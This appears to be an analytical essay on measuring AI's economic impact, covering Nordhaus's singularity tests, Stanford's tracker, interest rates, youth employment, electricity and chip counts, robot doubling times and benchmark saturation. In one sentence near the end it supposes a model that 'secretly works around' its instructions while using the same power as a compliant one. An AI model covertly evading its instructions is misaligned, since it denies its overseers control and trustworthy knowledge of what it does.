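Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021) proposes six tests for an "economic singularity", the point after which better information technology makes growth accelerate without limit. For practical purposes, he defines the singularity as the year when growth passes 20%.

His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If capital's relative price falls by 10% and the elasticity is 1.25, firms buy so much more capital that their spending on it rises by 2.7% relative to their spending on labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, that relative spending falls by 5%. So when the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of costs grows as machines improve, and growth keeps accelerating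 because machines can make more machines. If it is below 1, labour's share grows instead, and the need for labour limits economic growth.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous (close to 1) |
| Productivity growth | Acceleration | Negative |
| Capital share | Rise | Positive, but about a century away |
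| Capital-to-output ratio | Accelerating rise | Negative (slow fall since 1960) |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise | Positive, but over a century away |
| Mismeasured productivity | Faster productivity growth outside information technology | Negative |

The estimate of a century comes from a simulation in which growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%. The American capital share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. Nordhaus called this exercise primitive. It is seriously flawed as a forecast because a straight-line projection assumes that the trend won't accelerate, and the tests are supposed to detect acceleration.

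### The Stanford tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), also called the Transformation Tracker, turns this approach into a monthly scoreboard of 12 American series. These were its readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of private non-residential fixed assets |
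| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector |

The Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. It kept three of Nordhaus's tests and dropped the others, two of them because the data are hard to obtain. It dropped the capital-to-output ratio because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. Companies might build many data centres before automation raises output much, which would push the ratio up. But in an economy where robots build robots, output is AK (productivity times capital), so the ratio is 1/A and falls as each robot becomes more productive. Nordhaus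 counted the ratio's slow fall as evidence against a singularity, but the later stages of automation might also lower it.

The Lab scores each series as follows:

1. It converts every share s into ln(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit, and arranges each series so that a rise points towards transformation.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows departures from the trend to persist for a while.
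3. It simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019. It centres these on the trend's value in 2010 and doesn't extend the trend beyond that date.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

With a 5% threshold, each series has a 5% chance of reaching "strong" by luck. If the 12 series were independent, the chance of at least one false "strong" would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, and of two or more, 12%. Two strong readings are therefore not very surprising. Six readings at or above the 80th percentile are more surprising, since independent series would produce six or more only about 2% of the time.

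But the series aren't independent. Two of them include software, and output growth feeds directly into labour productivity growth. If the 12 were four groups of three identical series, the chance of at least one false "strong" would fall to 19%, but each false alarm would appear as three strong readings. Counting strong readings therefore overstates the evidence when several have the same cause.

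The treatment of old trends matters more. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points around its 2010 level. The 95th percentile is then 3.3 points above that level. The share reaches that percentile in 2021 and is rated "strong" even though its trend hasn't changed. The Lab chose this method because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. The method is defensible for measuring how far the economy has moved towards capital, but it can't show that AI has changed the economy's course. The Lab described both series rated "strong" in July as continuing their historical upward trends.

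Categories also hide small movements. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the tracker had three mild readings in May. A fourth appeared when the real interest rate moved up from neutral to mild, but the comment on it, "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution", was the same as in an earlier version of the tracker. Each series' percentile and recent slope are more informative than the number of mild readings.

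### What moves the capital share

Nordhaus measured the capital share as all income other than employees' pay. This includes depreciation, mineral royalties, interest and the earnings of the self-employed, so the measured share rises when a plumber leaves a job to start her own business, even though nothing has been automated. The figure for the whole economy also includes income from owner-occupied housing. Nordhaus noted that some economists attribute much of the rise in the capital share to housing or mismeasurement, and he considered the figures for nonfarm businesses cleaner.

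Even a perfectly measured capital share might not rise with automation. Suppose a product requires ten tasks, and a worker does each one for $10. Machines take over five tasks at the same cost, so capital receives 50% of the total. Then the machines become five times cheaper, and capital's share falls to 17% ($10 out of $60). Finally, machines take over three more tasks at the new price, and capital's share rises to 44% ($16 out of $36). Machines now do eight tasks, but capital's share is lower than when they did five.

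In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build these opposing forces into a model of the American economy in which tasks are complements, so the slowest-improving task limits total output. They simulate three futures: one where the capital share rises to 100%, one where it falls to zero because people always perform a few essential tasks, and one where it stays constant. Output per person is remarkably similar in all three for the next 75 years. The numbers are very preliminary, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had already automated. But if the model is roughly right, we can't infer much about growth in the coming decades from the capital share, or use growth to predict whether labour will keep its share of income.

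A very fast change would be easier to interpret. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If that fall took four years, the capital share would rise by almost 4 percentage points a year, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus projected. Housing and self-employment could hardly explain so fast a rise. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth, and an effect that small would be hard to separate from ordinary variation.

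The Lab's network-adjusted capital share includes suppliers, because an automated factory may buy its parts from firms that employ many people. Suppose a phone sells for $100. The company that assembles it pays $60 for components and keeps $40, of which $30 goes to capital and $10 to wages, so its own capital share is 75%. If the component makers pay $45 of their $60 in wages and $15 to capital, capital receives $30 + $15 = $45 of the $100 across the whole supply chain, and the network-adjusted share is 45%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and everything needed to make it, without human labour.

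This measure is closer to the mechanism behind explosive growth, and it suggests the opposite of what the ordinary capital share does. In July it was flat or falling slightly for electronics, and the highest figure for any sector was below its peak from earlier this century. The long rise in the overall capital share doesn't seem to come from production that needs less and less labour at every stage, at least in the industries where we would first expect to see it.

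### Interest rates: deriving the link to AI

Financial markets might reveal expectations about AI years before production changes. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Its argument starts from one person's decision to save.

Write c for a person's consumption this year and u′(c) for the value to them of one more dollar of it. Saving a dollar costs them u′(c) today. Next year they receive 1 + r dollars, where r is the real interest rate. If their consumption grows at rate g, each of those dollars is worth u′((1 + g)c). They discount this for impatience at rate ρ, and enjoy it only if they are still alive, which has probability 1 − δ. They stop adjusting their savings when the cost equals the expected benefit:

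u′(c) = (1 − δ) × (1 + r)/(1 + ρ) × u′((1 + g)c)

Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have more, and economists often represent this by u′(c) = c^(−θ). A higher θ means a stronger dislike of having much more in one year than in another. Substituting this in and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^θ / (1 − δ)

and when the rates are small, this is approximately

r = ρ + θg + δ

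The real interest rate is therefore impatience, plus growth multiplied by aversion to unequal consumption over time, plus the yearly risk of death. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1:

| What savers expect | Growth (g) | Yearly risk of death (δ) | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Moderate AI boom | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Risk of extinction from AI | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |

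People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. Both groups need a higher interest rate to persuade them to save, so a rate of 5% could reflect either expectation. Comparing different assets doesn't solve this. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) points out that an extra dollar is worth nothing after extinction or in a world where everyone already has all they want. A higher probability of either outcome therefore lowers the prices of all assets that pay out on a given future date by the same proportion.

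The table also assumes that savers are certain about future growth. Suppose they expect 1% growth for 20 years, followed by a possible jump to 30% for the next ten. If they were sure of the jump, the 30-year real rate would be about 11.7%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the rate would be only 4.1%, and with a 10% chance it would be 2.3%, barely above the 2% that would apply if they ruled it out. Savings are most valuable in the futures where people stay relatively poor, so those futures have the most influence on the rate. A low interest rate is good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they may still give it a substantial minority chance.

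### Do interest rates behave this way?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with inflation-linked bonds, whose yields give real rates directly, and with professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1 point. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates also tended to come before decades of faster growth. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. Population ageing and longer retirements also affect rates, and a central bank can hold yields down directly, as the Federal Reserve did until 1951. None of the growth forecasts in the data were close to 30%.

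The evidence on mortality comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same risk.

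In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. One reply, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the claim that prices reflect available information), argues that well-informed investors cannot profit from correcting such a mistake. A bet on early AI ties up their money until they are dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. They would do better to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move interest rates. This explains why prices might be slow to reflect a minority's beliefs. The argument is less convincing if investors expect others to adopt their view before AI arrives, because they could then sell at a profit while money still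 matters.

Decker (2025) raises another objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* If future goods are much better, a dollar may buy more satisfaction later than it does now, so people should save more and rates should fall. Chow and colleagues accept part of this. If new goods keep the value of extra spending high, as string quartets do in Trammell's model, expected abundance does not affect rates, although expected extinction still raises them.

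Uncertainty also lowers interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. With θ = 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. If savers also become unsure about growth, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their extra saving lowers the rate by the same two points.

The effect on interest rates also depends on who gains from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that will control automated labour in proportion to their wealth, and finds that expecting AI raises interest rates substantially before it arrives. In a later model by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate instead falls to near zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

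Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held when the researchers removed any three releases or controlled for other economic news.

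In the simplest version of the theory, these falls mean that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to do either, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which growth expectations rise but yields fall. For example, AI might enrich people who save most of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right. The Stanford tracker treats a *higher* real rate as evidence of transformation, so if investors keep reacting as they did in this period, good news about AI progress will lower the tracker's real-rate score.

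### Wages under full automation

Automation could raise or lower the average wage even if labour's share of income collapses, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If each worker produces $100,000 and labour receives 60%, the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker then rises tenfold while labour's share falls to 10%, the average wage rises to $100,000. If output per worker only triples with the same fall in labour's share, the average wage drops to $30,000.

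Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the growth models and find that AI typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income. Wages could still rise or fall, and *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* notes that standard models make different predictions about them, partly because they make different assumptions about scarcity. Once a robot can do everything a worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than it costs to rent the robot. If robots multiply while land and minerals stay scarce, each additional robot adds less output, so the rent falls and wages fall with it. If nothing else limits production, the rent and wages need not fall.

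Nordhaus's simulation is more optimistic because machines never replace workers perfectly. Labour's share shrinks towards zero, but wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80. As an example of workers whom machines did replace perfectly, he describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. Businesses paid a premium for them until calculating machines eliminated the demand.

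Average wages can also mislead because they cover only people who still have jobs. Suppose a firm has 90 workers earning $30 an hour and 10 juniors earning $15, for an average of $28.50. If it dismisses the juniors, the average rises to $30 without anyone getting a raise. Wage data are easier to interpret when statisticians follow the same people over time.

### Young workers in three countries

Unlike the other series, employment figures can be interpreted without a theory of asset prices or national income, but they do require a comparison group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could affect and tracks employment in them through payroll records from 25,000 American firms. The sample covered 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since then, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in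 the least exposed, a modest difference. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed, producing a gap of about 18% by April 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a similar gap of 19%.

The records are detailed and arrive quickly, but the Lab includes only firms that were in the data for all five years, so the sample misses any young people who are finding work at new companies. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

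*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. These results are compatible because hiring changes before headcount does. If a firm has 100 young workers and usually replaces the 30 who leave each year, a 20% cut in hiring means it recruits 24, so its young workforce falls by only 6% in the first year.

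*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused much of the decline. That explanation fits the American data less well, because they show growth in the least exposed jobs.

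Other studies the Lab cites make the American pattern harder to interpret. Researchers in Denmark found the same differences by age, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. But a study of American résumés and job postings found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. The Lab found that young workers did worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI, with no clear pattern where people mainly use it as a collaborator. This difference is some of the better evidence for a causal link, because interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

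This evidence makes it plausible that AI has affected young workers in some occupations, but an effect on total employment remains hard to find. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the labour market effects small and mixed so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, contrary to Brynjolfsson's view that firms had begun to benefit from their AI investment.

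The exposure rankings, too, are valid only while they match what AI can do. The Lab uses scores published in 2024, when AI could do far less. If AI can now do the work of an occupation scored as low-exposure, employment there will also fall, and the gap between the high- and low-exposure groups will shrink even as AI's effect on jobs grows.

### What AI share prices measure

In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell while AI advanced quickly. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof of exactly how the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI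 Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

Someone who used share prices to measure AI capability would have concluded that progress was faltering. But a share price is an estimate of the profits that will reach a company's shareholders, discounted by the return they require. If profits grow steadily, the formula is

price = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate of profit)

With a required return of 8% and profit growth of 5%, a share is worth 33 times next year's profit. If the required return rises to 9%, it is worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter with no change in expected profits or in what AI can do. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, none of which concerns whether the technology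 works.

A single episode can't show that mathematical breakthroughs have no effect on valuations, since prices might have fallen further without them. But there are general reasons to expect a weak link between the two. Chow and colleagues note that a private company might develop the decisive system, or a government might take over the company that does. Shares would also be worthless after human extinction, so fears about AI can lower their prices while hopes raise them.

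Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to discount profits. Suppose profits grow at the same rate as the economy, and the required return is ρ + θg. The formula gives a price of 1/(ρ + (θ − 1)g) times next year's profit. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, the price is 50 times next year's profit when growth is 1%, but only 20 times when growth is 4%. With θ = 1, growth doesn't change the price relative to next year's profit.

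Share prices are more useful for predicting investment. If a company's shares fall by a quarter, it has to issue a third more of them to raise the same sum for data centres.

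## Using physical quantities: electricity, chips and robots

Most of the indicators discussed so far depend on prices, so counting physical things looks like a way to avoid their problems. A kilowatt-hour in Ukraine in 1989 was the same amount of energy as a kilowatt-hour in Texas today, so it needs no adjustment for inflation or quality. Until 2005 the US Federal Reserve estimated monthly industrial production partly from the electricity that utilities delivered to factories (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil 2012, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*). Economists tested the idea under much harder conditions in the 1990s, when central planning ended in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union and official GDP became difficult to believe.

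### Electricity after communism

Ukraine's official GDP fell by 56% between 1989 and 1994. Electricity use fell far less, and employment fell by much more than the rise in unemployment and in the number of pensioners, according to *The Informal Economy in Eastern Europe* (1997), a report from the Berlin research institute DIW. One explanation was that people had moved into work that the statistics missed. In a 1995 article for a World Bank newsletter, the economists Istvan Dobozi and Gerhard Pohl advised readers to try power consumption data instead of GDP.

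Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, turned this advice into a calculation:

1. They assumed that 12% of Ukraine's output in 1989 was unofficial, meaning that firms or individuals deliberately hid it. If total output was 100, official output was 88.
2. They assumed that total output changed by the same percentage as electricity use, which put the total at about 75 in 1994.
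3. They reduced the official part in line with official GDP, from 88 to about 39.
4. They attributed the remaining 36 or so to the unofficial economy, which made it 48.5% of the total.

On these figures the economy shrank by a quarter rather than by more than half. Surveys gave this some support, as private and other non-state firms estimated that 47% to 59% of their activity was hidden. *How Large Was the Output Collapse in Russia?* (Gavrilenkov and Koen, 1994) reconciled Russia's production and consumption data and concluded that GDP had fallen by no more than a third, while official figures showed a fall of half. *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2000) put the average unregistered share in the former Soviet countries at 36% in 1994, up from 12% in 1989.

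So official statistics probably exaggerated the collapse, but the size of the exaggeration is much less clear. DIW repeated the Ukrainian calculation with two changes. It counted only commercial electricity, because it expected hidden activity to be concentrated in industry, farming, transport and other businesses rather than in households or local government. It also assumed that a 1% fall in output reduced electricity use by only 0.85%, since a half-idle factory uses more energy for each item it makes.

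| Ukraine, 1989 to 1994 | Fall in output | Unofficial share of total in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | 56% | not included |
| Kaufmann and Kaliberda | 25% | 48.5% |
| DIW | 41% | 34% |

Both calculations start from the same 12%, and neither set of assumptions is unreasonable.

The weak point is energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of output. Kaufmann and Kaliberda recognized that poor maintenance and a switch from gas to electric heating would raise electricity use per unit of output, while higher prices, better equipment and a move away from heavy industry would lower it. They assumed that these influences roughly cancelled out, and also tested milder assumptions, which still gave Ukraine an unofficial share of at least 44%.

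Hanousek and Palda (2004), in *Mission Implausible III*, objected that nothing guarantees such a balance. Czech energy use per $1,000 of GDP fell from 0.39 to 0.27 tonnes of oil equivalent between 1989 and 1998, while the European Union's barely changed. At the lower intensity, the same amount of energy could support 44% more output. Some of the fall may reflect better recording of output, because the calculation uses official GDP. But Czech iron and steel production also dropped from 21 million tons to 6 million between 1990 and 1997, which would cut energy use regardless of how output was recorded. *Do Power Consumption Data Tell the Story?* similarly found that structural change explained differences in electricity intensity across 18 post-socialist economies better than the hidden economy did.

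The method eventually produced impossible answers. Suppose official output is 84 and hidden output is 16. If official GDP then grows by 30% while better equipment keeps electricity use flat, official output reaches 109, but the method still puts total output at 100, so hidden output must be −9. Feige and Urban extended the calculations to 2001 in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries* and found negative hidden economies in ten countries, including Poland, Estonia and Kazakhstan. Higher starting values for the hidden economy removed most of the negative results for former Soviet countries, but nobody knew the right ones. For Kazakhstan, published estimates for 1989 ranged from 5% to 33%.

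Feige and Urban concluded that the method can't measure the size of a hidden economy but can still show its growth. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because they put the average growth of Romania's unrecorded economy at −247.5% a year, and an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. Their growth rates for *total* activity don't have this problem, but any unnoticed change in energy intensity still distorts them directly.

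Electricity use is a more reasonable guide to economic activity over short periods, when an economy's equipment and mix of industries have had little time to change. Aris (2026), in *Russia's falling power demand highlights growing stagnation*, still calls it a classic proxy and treats the 2025 fall in Russia's power demand as a sign of a slowdown.

### Night lights

US Air Force satellites used to detect moonlit clouds have also recorded the lights of towns since the 1970s. The images cover places that have no reliable economic accounts. The area around Ilakaka in Madagascar was dark in 1998, when people discovered sapphires nearby, and its lights spread rapidly over the next five years.

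Henderson and colleagues compared lights with GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. They found that 10% more light went with about 2.8% more GDP, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected every country in the same year. Light seems to grow about as fast as true income, but the GDP increase is well below 10% because light is a noisy measure. For example, producing more steel adds more visible light than producing more software of the same value. Under their model, the 2.8% figure implies that only around 30% of the variation in light growth reflects true economic growth.

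They didn't propose replacing GDP with lights. They combined the two:

best estimate = λ × official growth + (1 − λ) × growth predicted from lights

λ = (φ − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here φ is the share of the variation in official growth that reflects true growth, and ρ is the correlation between official growth and light growth. If the official figures are perfect, φ and λ are both 1 and the lights add no information. If φ is 0.6 and ρ² is 0.2, λ is one half. Henderson and colleagues gave the two measures roughly equal weight for countries with very weak statistics. If such a country reports growth of 2% and its lights predict 6%, the best estimate is 4%. The formula requires errors in the official figures to be unrelated to errors in the light data, which is plausible because the two sets of errors have separate causes.

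Lights can also reveal exaggerated GDP figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light goes with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. The gap remained after he accounted for many differences between countries, which makes it less likely that autocracies' economies simply grow in less visible ways. Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* reports that the overstatement is mostly in public investment and government consumption, and not in trade, where other countries can check the figures, a pattern that is hard to explain innocently.

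Inside Lighting (2026), a trade publication, reports that night-time radiance has fallen by 33% in France and 22% in the United Kingdom since 2014, partly because cities have switched to LEDs and partly because of efficiency rules and policies against light pollution. Applying the old coefficient to France would imply a loss of about a tenth of GDP. Better data processing can't fully solve this problem. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) built a comparable series for 1992 to 2023 by correcting for differences between two satellite systems and for sensors that reach their maximum over bright cities. Their series predicts local development better than the raw data, but it still measures light, and a town can now get the same use from its streets with less light.

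### From electricity to effective compute

AI has its own version of energy intensity, and it changes much faster. What matters for capability is closer to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms and expressed as the amount of older-style computing it replaces:

effective compute = power × calculations per unit of energy × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that in one year the power supplied to AI chips rises by 50%, new chips do 40% more calculations with the same energy, and better algorithms need only a third as many calculations for the same result.

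| Link | Growth in the year | Cumulative growth |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Calculations per unit of energy | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 6.3 times |

An analyst who tracks only electricity use sees growth of 50% and misses a further 4.2-fold increase in effective compute, because the energy needed for a given amount of effective compute has fallen by 76% in a year. In the Czech case, a 31% fall in energy intensity over nine years was enough to undermine the electricity method.

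Algorithms contribute most of the growth in this example and are the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Across that range, efficiency multiplies by 1.8 to 5.3 a year. With the table's figures for power and hardware, effective compute would multiply by 3.8 to 11 a year.

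Training a model and running it also need separate chains, because a single figure for algorithmic efficiency can't cover both. A developer might find a way to answer users' questions with a tenth of the computing without reducing the computing needed for training.

### How much outsiders can observe

| Link | What outsiders can check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Grid connections, substations, cooling equipment | Actual use; the share that goes to AI |
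| Chips | Makers' sales and production capacity | Owners, location, chips in storage |
| Calculations | Published chip speeds | How busy the chips are |
| Algorithms | Published methods and models | Methods that developers keep secret |

Electricity figures are the most familiar, but they cover far more than AI. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the agency's November 2026 projection that this would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The projection implies that data centre use would grow by about 16% a year. Total electricity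 generation, which the Stanford tracker follows, is an even weaker guide to AI because it includes power for all other uses.

Announced projects are a less reliable indicator than electricity already in use. The agency notes that plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that developers won't build all of them. The total gigawatts in press releases therefore reflect developers' plans more than actual capacity.

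Chip counts measure AI more directly. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold so far had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. The estimate relies heavily on companies' revenue and disclosures, and it goes out of date quickly, since the total would more than triple within a year if that trend continued.

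The 16% and threefold growth figures can both be right. The electricity figure is a projection that includes ordinary web hosting and storage, while the chip figure covers only AI hardware and includes gains in that hardware's speed.

Even "H100 equivalents" aren't a purely physical unit, because someone has to choose how much weight to give each feature of a chip. Chips differ in calculating speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. A chip with twice the calculating speed of an H100 but the same memory might count as two H100s for one job and barely more than one for another. Wartime statisticians faced the same difficulty when they added tanks to aircraft.

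Sales figures also don't show what happens to chips after they are sold. If chips are smuggled past export controls, the worldwide total is still right but the national totals are wrong. Chips waiting in a warehouse for a power connection count as much as chips in use, and so do broken ones unless someone subtracts them. An operator who raises average use from 30% to 45% of rated speed gets 50% more calculations without buying more chips. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing between training, research and customers, so a large increase in internal use could go unnoticed.

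Comparing the links can expose some of these errors, because chips can't run without electricity. Suppose each chip needs 1 kilowatt, including cooling. A company that says it is running a million chips at one site needs a gigawatt there. If the site's total supply is 300 megawatts, it can run 300,000 at most. Chips also turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a gigawatt of heat is much harder to hide than what the chips are calculating.

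### How fast robots and factories double

If AI begins to transform physical production, robots and factories will be worth counting as well as chips. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a process in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, continue with fully automated factories, and eventually reach very small machines that copy themselves. They estimate that the automated factories could replicate about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the mental work. They suggest that the tiny machines could replicate in days or weeks, partly by analogy with living things.

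This suggests an indicator, the time such a stock of machines takes to double. If it grows from N₀ to N₁ over t years,

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁ / N₀)

A physical stock that grows by 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years. Its doubling time needs no deflator and doesn't depend on what people like to buy. These are advantages over GDP. Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

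Deciding what to count in the stock is difficult. Suppose 1,000 robots assemble another 1,000 robots in a year, using motors and chips from factories that double only every five years. The number of robots appears to double annually, and it can keep doing so while the suppliers have spare capacity. After that, robot production can't grow faster than the supply of parts, which grows about 15% a year. The first year's growth isn't self-replication, because most of the system that made the robots wasn't replicating.

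A useful version would therefore need separate counts of robots, chip plants, mines, power stations and any other equipment the robots depend on, taken on at least two dates, and a record of how much wore out between them. It would also need to record the human hours and outside parts that went into the new equipment. The slowest-growing essential component then limits how long the rest can keep growing at their present rate. Companies have some of these data, but no statistical office currently compiles them into such an account.

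Even a self-sufficient system would run into limits on metals, energy, land and permission to build. A longer doubling time might mean that robots had become less productive, or only that a government had stopped approving mines. The indicator would also react late, because AI could do a great deal of research, persuasion or hacking on existing computers long before anyone counted a second generation of factories.

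### What the machines are for

Physical counts are hard to fake, but Goodhart's law still applies to them. Kaufmann and Kaliberda listed underreported electricity use among the possible errors in their work. If a law limited the power used for training, developers would have more reason to buy efficient chips and improve their algorithms. Power would then become a worse measure of capability just as regulators began to rely on it. A limit on the number of chips would encourage manufacturers to make bigger ones.

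The counts are most informative as upper limits. A country with 300 megawatts for AI can't be running a million 1-kilowatt chips, whatever its government announces. But the counts don't show what the chips are used for. A gigawatt of running chips might be producing medical research or spam, and a model that follows its instructions can use exactly as much electricity as one that secretly works around them. The location of a data centre also doesn't show who gains from it, since residents may pay more for power while the customers live in another country and the shareholders in a third.

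## Keeping AI capability tests readable as models improve

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, because counts of chips and kilowatt-hours don't show it. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, usually as the percentage a model gets right. Fixing the set makes scores from different years comparable, but it also means no score can exceed 100%. A benchmark starts to saturate before any model reaches 100%, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

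FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated in 14 months. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a far better model could gain only 2.4 more points, so the test had almost no room to register the advance when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

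Percentage scores also distort the pace of progress as they rise. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every quarter. If its score starts at 5%, it rises to 14%, 32%, 59%, 81%, 93% and 97% over the next six quarters. The model improves at a steady rate, but its score seems to speed up and then stall.

Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, which starts a new series of scores. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1, but there is no obvious way to compare these scores with scores on MMLU.

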